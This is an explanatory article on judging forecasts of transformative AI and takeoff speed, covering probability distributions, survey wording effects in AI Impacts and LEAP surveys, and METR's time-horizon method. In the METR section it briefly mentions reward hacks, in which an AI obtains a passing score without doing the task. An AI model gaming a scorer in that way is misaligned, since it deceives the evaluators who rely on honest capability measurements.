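# How to judge forecasts of transformative AI and rapid takeoff: standards of evidence

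## What is being forecast, and what each community accepts as evidence

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate when artificial intelligence will change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and how fast change will come after that. Most depend on an earlier milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a level such as AGI. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and forecasters call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts.

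Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found most of the literature outside academic journals, on research groups' blogs, online forums and prediction platforms, but judged it highly influential in industry and government. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers directed and checked it. Academic machine learning researchers tend to want a measurement, preferably one that somebody else has repeated. Long-range forecasters will also accept an extrapolated trend, a model with estimated inputs, or the judgment of a person with a good record.

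### Three claims in one forecast

The forecast "AGI by 2030, and AI far beyond any human a year later" contains three claims, and good evidence for one may give little support to the others.

One claim is that AI will reach the stated level at all. For a narrow ability, a demonstration settles this. The philosopher Dan Williams recounts that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have since verified the proof (*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, 2026). General ability is harder to settle, because nobody can demonstrate it before it exists. People instead argue about whether present methods can reach it with more computing power and data, or whether those methods lack something. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that they do, because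 language models have no model of the world and cannot plan.

To support the claim about the date, a forecaster has to say which quantity is growing, how fast, how far it still has to go, and why the growth should continue. The forecaster also has to say which stage the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is widely deployed; and when it has a measurable effect on the economy. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. A date may also depend on an unstated condition. The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, admitted in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had never been clear whether its dates described what will happen or what would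 happen if nobody slowed AI down. It now forecasts the latter.

The speed of progress after the milestone depends on how much AI research AI can do, how quickly further progress gets harder, and which steps (building chips, running long experiments) still take time. Trends from before AGI are only indirect evidence of this speed. A forecaster can expect the milestone to come later and still expect faster progress after it. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a date for the full automation of coding about a year and a half later than the one from the group's own model. But Lifland's date for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model's takeoff seemed too slow.

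Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, makes a similar distinction. In Williams's view, the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, and change the world more gradually, than people with short timelines expect. So a critic who refutes a predicted date has not yet refuted the claim that AI will eventually become transformative.

### Reading a distribution over dates

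A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Here is an invented example for the arrival of AGI:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 12% | 34% |
| 2030 | 10% | 44% |
| 2031 | 8% | 52% |
| 2032 | 6% | 58% |
| 2033–2040 | 22% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | 100% |

The *mode* is the most likely single year, here 2028. The *median* is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, about three quarters of the way through 2031. The *tail* is the probability far from the bulk of the distribution, here a 20% chance that AGI comes after 2040 or never. All three describe the same forecast. A newspaper could base the headline "Expert predicts AGI in 2028" on the mode, even though the expert gives an 86% chance that AGI won't arrive that year.

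The median also moves later as years pass without AGI, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Suppose AGI doesn't arrive in 2027 or 2028. The 22% assigned to those years is ruled out, leaving 78%. The new median is the date by which half of that remainder, 39 points, has accumulated. In the original table, the cumulative probability reaches 61% (22 + 39) early in 2034. That is more than two years after the original median.

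Journalists made this mistake in the winter of 2025–26. *AI 2027* depicts AI taking over AI research in 2027, which was roughly its authors' modal year. When the AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and others reported a long delay. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the articles compared the old mode with the new model's output when every input is set to its median, which is neither a mode nor a median of the forecast. The articles also attributed the website's default settings, which were Lifland's, to the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. A like-for-like comparison shows that Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

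That is still a slip of two years or more in nine months, so the newspapers were right that the forecast had moved but wrong about the numbers. The group shares the blame. It concedes that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and in August 2026 Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that one could still debate whether the scenario's dates meant the median or the mode. Specialists make similar mistakes. Sarma and colleagues say that Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, although he had announced a median of 2028 in February 2025.

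### The academic standard

Machine learning is an experimental field, and its usual evidence is a benchmark result, which compares a new method's score on a fixed set of tasks with the scores of older methods. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) describes how conference papers present such results as "wins" over the state of the art. A win is interesting only if the paper's new idea caused it, but many other things can cause one, such as more careful tuning of the training settings than rivals did or a luckier random starting point.

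Researchers therefore use controlled comparisons, which hold everything fixed except the thing being tested. A close relative is the *ablation*, in which they remove one component of a system, train it again and measure how much performance drops. If a system with three new parts gains five points, and loses four of them when one part is removed, that part accounted for most of the gain. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that researchers too often proposed many changes at once without ablations, when sometimes a single change had produced the whole gain. Replication by other groups and peer review provide further checks.

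The field endorses this standard more consistently than it follows it, and both of those papers were written because researchers kept falling short. Lipton and Steinhardt also grant that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can require too much computing power to be practical. That limit matters more now than in 2018, since hardly any university could afford to retrain a leading model with one part missing.

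These standards guard against false positives, exciting results that turn out not to be real. The history of AI has given people reason to worry about them. The expert systems boom of the 1980s led to many start-ups and government programmes, and the field has been through "winters" in which progress stalled. A researcher who knows that history, and who has seen a five-point gain vanish under a fairer comparison, will be slow to accept a graph that projects superintelligence.

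### The forecasting standard

Forecasters, by contrast, are asked for a date, or at least a probability, for an event that no experiment can produce in advance.

Forecasters use trend extrapolation, reference classes and calibrated judgment. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. For example, a forecaster might project the growth in computing power that developers use to train leading models, which has been roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to figures that Sarma and colleagues cite. A *reference class* is a set of similar past cases that supplies a starting estimate. The choice of class can determine the forecast. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and it is not obvious which of these AGI would resemble. *Calibrated* judgment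 comes from people whose stated probabilities have matched how often events happened, so about 70% of the events they called 70% likely occurred.

Explicit models tie these together. The simplest one in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI that its developer would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model tracks *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date in the spring of 2028.

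None of the three inputs is a measurement in the academic sense. For the first, Kokotajlo weighed an experiment against a survey. The experiment, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2, while the survey, of Anthropic's staff, averaged 4. METR thought its figure was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With 1.2 as the starting point, the same calculation gives 33 months. The forecasters then adjust for whatever the model may have missed. Lifland moves the date later to allow for unknown mistakes, because he did the same with the group's previous model and came to think the adjustment was right.

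To researchers used to testing claims with ablations, these forecasts look like guesses stated with unwarranted precision. The forecasters would partly agree that they are guessing. They argue that stating their guesses explicitly lets a critic change one and see how the forecast date moves, and that anyone who plans for AGI without such numbers is relying on unstated guesses.

They most want to avoid warning too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI planning to military planning, where staffs prepare for contingencies without first agreeing how probable they are.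 The analogy supports taking a forecast seriously at a probability of 10%, but judging whether the probability is 10% or 60% still depends on the quality of the evidence.

### Why the standards collide over AGI

On most questions the two standards coexist easily. A forecast about next year's benchmark scores resolves next year, and everybody can look.

AGI has never happened, so nobody can have a track record of forecasting it, and skill at related tasks may not carry over. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the largest survey of AI researchers, cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same point and adds that proven forecasters earned their records on near-term current events, which may be poor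 practice for forecasting something radically new.

There is also little data. The influential models come from single teams or individuals, and according to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. An academic would call that a reason to withhold belief, but academics could also do this work themselves.

AI also advances too quickly for peer review to supply a current picture, although review still catches errors. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading laboratories each released a major new model. Grace and colleagues sent out their survey in 2023 and published it in a journal in October 2025, and early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large one. Bengio, Clare and their co-author Carina Prunkl had to issue updates between annual editions of their report,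 and they gave the reason in the title of their article for the AI news site Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. By the figures Williams cites, the length of software task that AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, after a paper has spent nine months in review, the newest systems can complete tasks five to eight times as long as the systems it describes could.

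Sarma and colleagues wonder whether the whole field is "pre-paradigmatic", the historian Thomas Kuhn's word for a science whose members do not yet share a standard of evidence. If it is, more data might not end the argument. This seems a little too pessimistic, because both camps accept a resolved short-range prediction as some evidence, though they disagree about how much it supports longer-range forecasts.

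### Who is on which side

The communities differ, but the division between them is not strict. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.86 on "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", while academics and engineers averaged about 3. On whether existing methods can produce AGI, safety researchers averaged 3.57 and the others about 2.3. Safety researchers and forecasters are different groups, though they overlap heavily, and these answers predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

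In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote the complaint about missing ablations, distinguishes an "Engineering" approach, which reasons from existing systems and their present problems, from a "Philosophy" approach, which reasons about very advanced systems in the limit. Each side tends to think the other is wasting its time, and Steinhardt estimated that the median machine learning researcher has about zero sympathy for Philosophy. Steinhardt started mostly on the Engineering side but came to think both approaches are necessary. Under a later post in the series, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a commenter defending the post estimated that the field defaults to 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy when making predictions, and argued for something closer to an even split. Trend forecasters are somewhere between the two approaches, since they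 start from data and then extrapolate well beyond it.

Some organisations work to both standards. METR runs randomised experiments on how AI affects programmers, and also publishes the task-length trend that many forecasts extrapolate. Epoch AI compiles data on computing power and benchmarks and uses them to build timeline models. Contributors to the report by Bengio and colleagues include university researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the prominent sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and the takeoff modeller Tom Davidson; Lifland was a reviewer. Not all academics have long timelines. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be five to twenty years away, and even LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail. Forecasters also disagree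 with each other. In January 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland had medians for AGI about four years apart, although they had built a model together.

### The order of judging

The first step in judging a forecast is to establish exactly what would count as its coming true, and at which stage. The next is to check whether the underlying measurement captures the ability the forecast is about, because even a well-fitted trend in the wrong quantity gives a date for the wrong event. The reader can then check whether the trend is long and steady enough to support a date, identify the numbers that were chosen rather than measured, and rerun the model with different ones. The takeoff claim needs its own examination, along with any evidence of how much AI already speeds up AI research. The forecaster's record comes late because a good record on other questions cannot make up for a fault found in the earlier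 steps.

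## Fixing the question before reading the survey answers

Suppose that at the end of 2030 an AI can do the work of most lawyers and programmers at three times their cost, cannot fold laundry, and runs only inside the company that built it. Someone who predicted "AGI by 2030" could claim success, and a critic could call the prediction a failure, because it had no *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. Without these rules, nobody can score the forecast, and two people who name the same year may be predicting different events.

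Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem in surveys, because hundreds of people read the same sentence and each decides privately what the unspecified parts mean. Changing a few words can then move the average answer by decades.

### Writing a question that can resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a usable example. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer a new set of questions about AI roughly every month. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI and pinned the event down like this:

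| What the question writer has to decide | LEAP's choice |
|---|---|
| Which work? | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation |
| Better than whom? | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards |
| At what price? | Running costs of at most five times the equivalent human labour |
| At which stage? | Commercially available |
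| Who judges? | More than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists |
| By when? | Before 2100, and if so, in which year |

Under these criteria, the laundry doesn't matter, and the imaginary AI can cost three times as much as a human. It still fails because nobody outside its maker can buy it and because law and programming are only two occupations.

The panel's vote is the weak point. No one could test an AI in every office job, so the panel has to use its judgment, and its members may disagree about which tasks are economically useful. A mechanical rule avoids that problem. In the same round, the institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks from METR's benchmark that take a human expert eight hours or more. Anyone will be able to look up the answer, but an AI could pass that test without being useful for legal work. Question writers usually give up some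 relevance to get a clear resolution, and a reader should consider how much.

Even a well-specified question needs careful reading. The institute's headline gives experts' median forecast for AGI as 2050, but that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would and, if it did, a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so the overall median is about 2057. These results are approximate because the medians of two separate answers needn't belong to the same expert. The definition also shifts slightly, since a footnote to the same post describes AGI as beating "the top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

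### One event, two descriptions, 69 years

The largest survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), shows how much can go wrong even when the wording looks precise. AI Impacts, a research group, collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in a leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%. A random pilot group had responded more often when offered $50, so AI Impacts offered the money to everybody. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

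AI Impacts asked two randomly assigned groups about human-level AI in different ways. One group read about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other read about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

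*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 1,714 answers about tasks combine into a 50% chance by 2047, and the 774 about occupations into a 50% chance by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance are much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

Respondents put full automation of labor 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, which is hard to make sense of. An occupation consists of tasks, and coordinating those tasks is itself a task, so a machine that beats people at every task also beats them at every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, when AI Impacts used nearly the same questions, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

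Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they note some differences between the two sets of questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name a job likely to be among the last automated. Automation may seem further away to someone picturing a surgeon than to someone reading the phrase "every task". Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite being told not to. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, and until somebody does, the statement "researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" describes only the answer to one wording of the question.

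### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

A second split ran through the survey. Half of the respondents got a *fixed-probabilities* question: in how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the milestone? The other half got a *fixed-years* question: how likely is the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years? (For occupations the last figure was 50 years. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that results would stay comparable.)

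A person with a settled probability distribution would describe the same curve either way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that AI Impacts published, lists the raw answers, and they describe two different curves. These are the medians for high-level machine intelligence:

| Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
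|---|---|
| 10% chance in 5 years | Within 10 years: 10% |
| 50% chance in 20 years | Within 20 years: 30% |
| 90% chance in 50 years | Within 40 years: 50% |

The median researcher who was asked for years gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2043, 20 years after the survey. The median researcher who was asked for probabilities gave a 30% chance by the same date. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. They don't know which version of the question gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally, and the published estimate of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

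The raw answers also allow the cleanest comparison between tasks and occupations, because both fixed-years versions included the 20-year mark. At 20 years, the median answer was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

Grace and colleagues accept that effects of this size count against the accuracy of even the combined forecasts, but they still think researchers' guesses deserve a place beside other evidence. Whatever the wording, the survey shows that forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Even the 2023 group with the later forecast of the two expected high-level machine intelligence in 34 years, sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. A question whose wording skews the answers can still show a change over time if it is asked the same way of similar people. AI Impacts did add four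 venues in 2023, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the other respondents. The group ran the survey again in 2024 but, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, had not published those results as of October 2025.

Answers about takeoff are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. AI Impacts presented some respondents with the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. It asked others to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and estimate the chance of a dramatic speed-up, for example tenfold, within two years. Their median was 20%. A third group gave a median chance of 10% to AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years, and 60% within thirty. Both the even chance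 and the 10% are real survey results, and a writer could quote either as researchers' view of an intelligence explosion.

### From three numbers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts made their own choices when they turned these pairs into the published distribution.

The researchers first cleaned the data. Some respondents had entered a calendar year, such as "2033", instead of a number of years, such as "10". Another problem was that 196 had given lower probabilities for later dates, which is impossible because an event that happens by one date has also happened by every later date. The researchers recorded answers of "never" as 100,000,000 years.

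Next, the analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of lopsided curves for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times. Two numbers determine each curve's shape and scale. The fit minimises the sum of the squared errors (*p* − *F*(*t*))² over the three points, where *p* is the probability the respondent gave at time *t* and *F* is the fitted cumulative curve. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve often misses at least one of the points.

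Adamczewski found that some of the gamma curves fitted to respondents' answers missed those answers badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, or odds of several thousand to 1. Squared error gives this error little weight because it treats a ten-point gap near certainty the same as a ten-point gap near 50%. Adamczewski tried a penalty that accounts for the difference, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three data points exactly, but neither changed the combined forecast much.

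The method of averaging matters more. Averaging the years themselves gives a useless result. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor is about 784,000 years, and because "never" was entered as 100 million years, three such answers among the roughly 390 people asked are enough to produce it. AI Impacts instead takes the mean of everyone's probability curves at each year, while Adamczewski takes the median.

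Suppose five people put the probability of transformative AI by 2040 at 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. For 2080, their probabilities are 5%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100%, with a mean of 72% and a median of 95%. The median curve starts lower and finishes higher, so it makes the panel look more certain about when the change will come, even though both curves summarize the same answers. Adamczewski found this pattern in the real survey data on every question examined.

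Adamczewski also merged the two descriptions of human-level AI, giving tasks and occupations equal weight. The table shows when each version of the analysis reaches a given probability. (Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116.)

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
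| Both together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the forecasts above it. Merging alone can't produce an earlier date, because the mean of two curves always lies between them. The early date comes from using the median, and Adamczewski reports "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

One reason to merge the two dates is how people quote the survey. Adamczewski checked the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing it. Seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations. A single number would stop writers from choosing the date they like. But if respondents understood the two descriptions differently, the merged date of 2073 is the answer to a question nobody asked them. It seems better to always print both dates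 together.

Any single date also hides how far the respondents disagree. In Adamczewski's merged version, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. In the answers about occupations alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average of 50% would describe almost nobody. The narrow band around the curve in the published graph shows how precisely the sample estimates the average, not how much respondents disagree. It would get narrower still if AI Impacts surveyed more people who disagreed just as much.

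### A survey result without a date

Another result often cited against short timelines comes from the AGI chapter of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025). According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and also sought the views of the wider field. Of the 475 people who responded, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

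That question is about a method and gives no date. A researcher who expects someone to find the necessary new approach by 2029 would answer "very unlikely", and so would one who thinks AGI is centuries away. A third might think that scaling will work but take until 2060, and answer "likely". Deriving a timeline from the 76% would also require asking respondents how soon they expect a new approach and how much of the current one it would keep.

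The result is relevant to whether existing methods can reach AGI, and so to any forecast that only projects more computing power. But it is dated even for that purpose, because "current" meant the methods of 2024 or early 2025. If a company takes a language model from that period and adds a new kind of training, the survey's wording doesn't settle whether that counts as scaling an old approach or finding a new one. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, also changed "current approaches" to "language models" and generalized from 475 respondents to AI researchers as a whole. Of those respondents, 67% were academics and 19% were from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

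### A share of votes reported as a probability

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel designed to fix several of these faults. It has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in past forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most questions have definite resolution criteria, and participants explain their reasoning in writing. The panel is meant to run until 2028.

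One of the first questions described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's figure for "rapid" was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented it as the chance experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline.

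A share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. To see the difference here, let *p* be an expert's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The share that the expert should expect is

*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

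An expert with *p* = 20%, *a* = 85% and *b* = 10% would expect a share of 17% + 8%, or 25%. Solving for *p* gives *p* = (*s* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*), so the probability implied by the reported 23% depends on *a* and *b*. With the same *a* and *b*, it is about 17%. If the expert thinks that only 70% of colleagues would recognise rapid progress, and that none would see it where there was none, it is 33%. The share equals the probability if everyone on the panel is certain to be right, or if the panel's errors happen to cancel.

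The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The expert with *p* = 20% thinks "rapid" will get either 85% of the votes or, more probably, 10%. The expert's best answer is the average, 25%, if the rule penalises squared errors, as LEAP's did, but 10% if it penalises absolute errors. Few people will have worked this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one forecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question. Some respondents probably just wrote down their probability of rapid progress, and nobody can now tell how each respondent read the question.

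Readers on an online forum spotted the problem within weeks of publication, in November 2025. The institute's researchers discussed it with them and by early December had corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The critics also objected to the options. Panelists choose the best match of three scenarios, so a world with almost no progress would count as "slow", even though the slow scenario has AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. One critic found that wildly optimistic for 2030, while some panelists thought it had already happened. The institute promised to add the words "best matching" wherever it reported the result.

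The researchers had a fair reason for asking such an odd question. They wanted to score the answers one day, and since no instrument measures "rapid progress", a panel vote was the best method available. They also pointed out that this was one question out of 18, and that their main findings rested on many others. Both points hold, although few of the other questions were about AI progress in general, which made this one especially quotable. The AGI question of 2026 also relies on a panel vote, but uses it better. Respondents give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which either happens or doesn't, so their answers really are probabilities.

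### Whose answers to trust

Once the question is fixed, the remaining concern is who answered it. AI Impacts drew a broad sample by writing to everyone it could find who had published at the chosen venues. To check for bias, Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The dates people gave did not differ significantly by citation count. The shortage of industry researchers is a bigger concern because they are the most likely to have seen unreleased models.

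Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. This makes it less likely that believers in imminent AGI were overrepresented in the survey, but it also means that most of the dates came from people who had not studied the question closely.

Superforecasters, by contrast, have proven skill at estimating probabilities but know less about the field. In LEAP, their forecasts were still close to the experts'. Their median year for AGI, again assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. For the eight-hour software tasks, it was 2028, compared with 2030. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but superforecasters read what experts write, so the two sets of forecasts aren't independent. Both groups can also be wrong. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters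 Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that, on one hard programming benchmark, a model reached the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 soon after the survey closed.

Staff at the leading AI companies see new systems months before anyone else, and many own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of an employee's forecast reflects inside knowledge and how much reflects financial interest. The knowledge should help most with forecasts for the next year or two, since knowing what a company will release in the spring doesn't help much in predicting 2040. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of these companies predict. They also compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons,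 where chance alone would produce about 20. These comparisons reveal little about the people with the most inside knowledge and the most at stake, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at one of five leading AI companies.

The widest gaps appear when respondents choose themselves. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites anybody to take an online forecasting survey, and reports that the previous year's participants had a median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. That is 17 years earlier than AI Impacts' 2047, but the surveys differed in more than whether they asked forecasting enthusiasts or working researchers. The AI Futures Project counted only cognitive tasks, while AI Impacts counted every task, and the AI Futures Project's participants answered after another year or more of rapid progress. Finding out how much of the gap comes from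 who was asked would require putting the same question to both groups in the same month.

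## Checking what a capability measurement measures

Forecasters who prefer data to opinion surveys usually start from METR's *time horizon*, which measures an AI's ability by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks it can do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart of these horizons with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

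Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. Whether this means the model could take over nearly five hours of an office worker's day is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a typing test can be accurate to within a word a minute and still be a poor predictor of who would make a good secretary.

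### How METR gets from tasks to hours

METR starts by choosing tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, used 170, and version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One of the longer tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes programmers about eight hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result, and it has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

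METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the ordinary average is 2.5 hours and the geometric mean is 2 hours, the square root of 1 × 4. METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

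Next, METR gives the AI tools and adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks, so that the AI doesn't fail for trivial reasons. The AI then attempts every task six to eight times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for *reward hacks*, in which the AI gets a passing score without doing the task. The horizon doesn't depend on how long the AI takes. The AI is usually several times faster than a person, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for five hours.

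METR now has a success rate for each task and fits a curve through them. The curve is *logistic*, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the predicted success rate is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

For each AI, the fit estimates *h*, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and β, how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The estimates are the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Because some tasks are close variants of each other, METR groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

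Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and the answer depends heavily on β. These are the horizons for an AI with Opus 4.5's *h* and two possible values of β:

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
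| 80% | 72 min | 29 min |
| 90% | 32 min | 7 min |

The lower value is realistic. METR measured horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. A horizon quoted without its success rate can therefore be ambiguous by a factor of about ten.

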